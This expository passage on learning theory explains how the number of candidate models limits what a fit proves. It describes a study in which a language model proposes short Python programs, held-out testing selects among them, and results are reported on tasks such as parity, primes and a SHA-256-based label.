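The number of guesses also determines how much a fit proves. Suppose Merlin may try at most a million models, all fixed before the data. If one of them fits 32 examples, the union bound guarantees, with 99 per cent confidence, only that its true error is at most 44 per cent. If one fits 200 examples, the bound falls to about 9 per cent. But a million random guesses would almost never include a model that fits 200 examples, unless the list happened to be weighted towards the right kind of rule.

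Listing programs in order of length soon becomes infeasible, since there are already about $10^{21}$ strings of ten characters. Singhal and colleagues replaced the random list with a language model. They gave GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, 100 labelled examples, had it propose at most five Python programs, and used another 100 examples to choose among them.

With inputs of 100 bits or digits, the method reached 100 per cent test accuracy on 10 of 13 tasks, including the parity of 10 unknown bits, palindromes and prime numbers. Neural networks with over a billion weights, trained from scratch on the same 200 examples, scored close to 50 per cent on most tasks. In some experiments, the method learned from inputs of length 10 and found programs that worked equally well at length 100.

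The search works only if the language model is reasonably likely to propose a good program. If each proposal is good with probability one half, eight proposals give about a 99.5 per cent chance of at least one good program. If the probability is 1 per cent, reaching the same chance takes about 530 proposals. The language model doesn't have to be trustworthy, because the program is chosen by testing the proposals on held-out examples. If one of five proposals gets all 100 held-out examples right, its true error is at most about 6 per cent, with 99 per cent confidence.

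Most of the tasks involve textbook rules that were probably in the language model's training data, which must have made good proposals more likely. When the label depended on whether the number plus 47 was prime, accuracy fell to 80.6 per cent. Singhal and colleagues also tried five ordinary datasets, on subjects such as income and diabetes, and rescaled the columns so that the language model wouldn't recognise the data. The method did best on one and came within two percentage points of the best standard method on the other four. This is a respectable result, but it shows no general advantage on data that may have no short exact rule.

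On one of the 13 tasks, the method's accuracy was 50.1 per cent, no better than chance. The label was a parity computed with SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function that turns any input into 256 random-looking bits. Python's standard library includes it, so a program for this rule can be very short, and Arthur could check it quickly. But changing a single digit of the input scrambles the whole output, and the examples contain almost no information about which program to propose.
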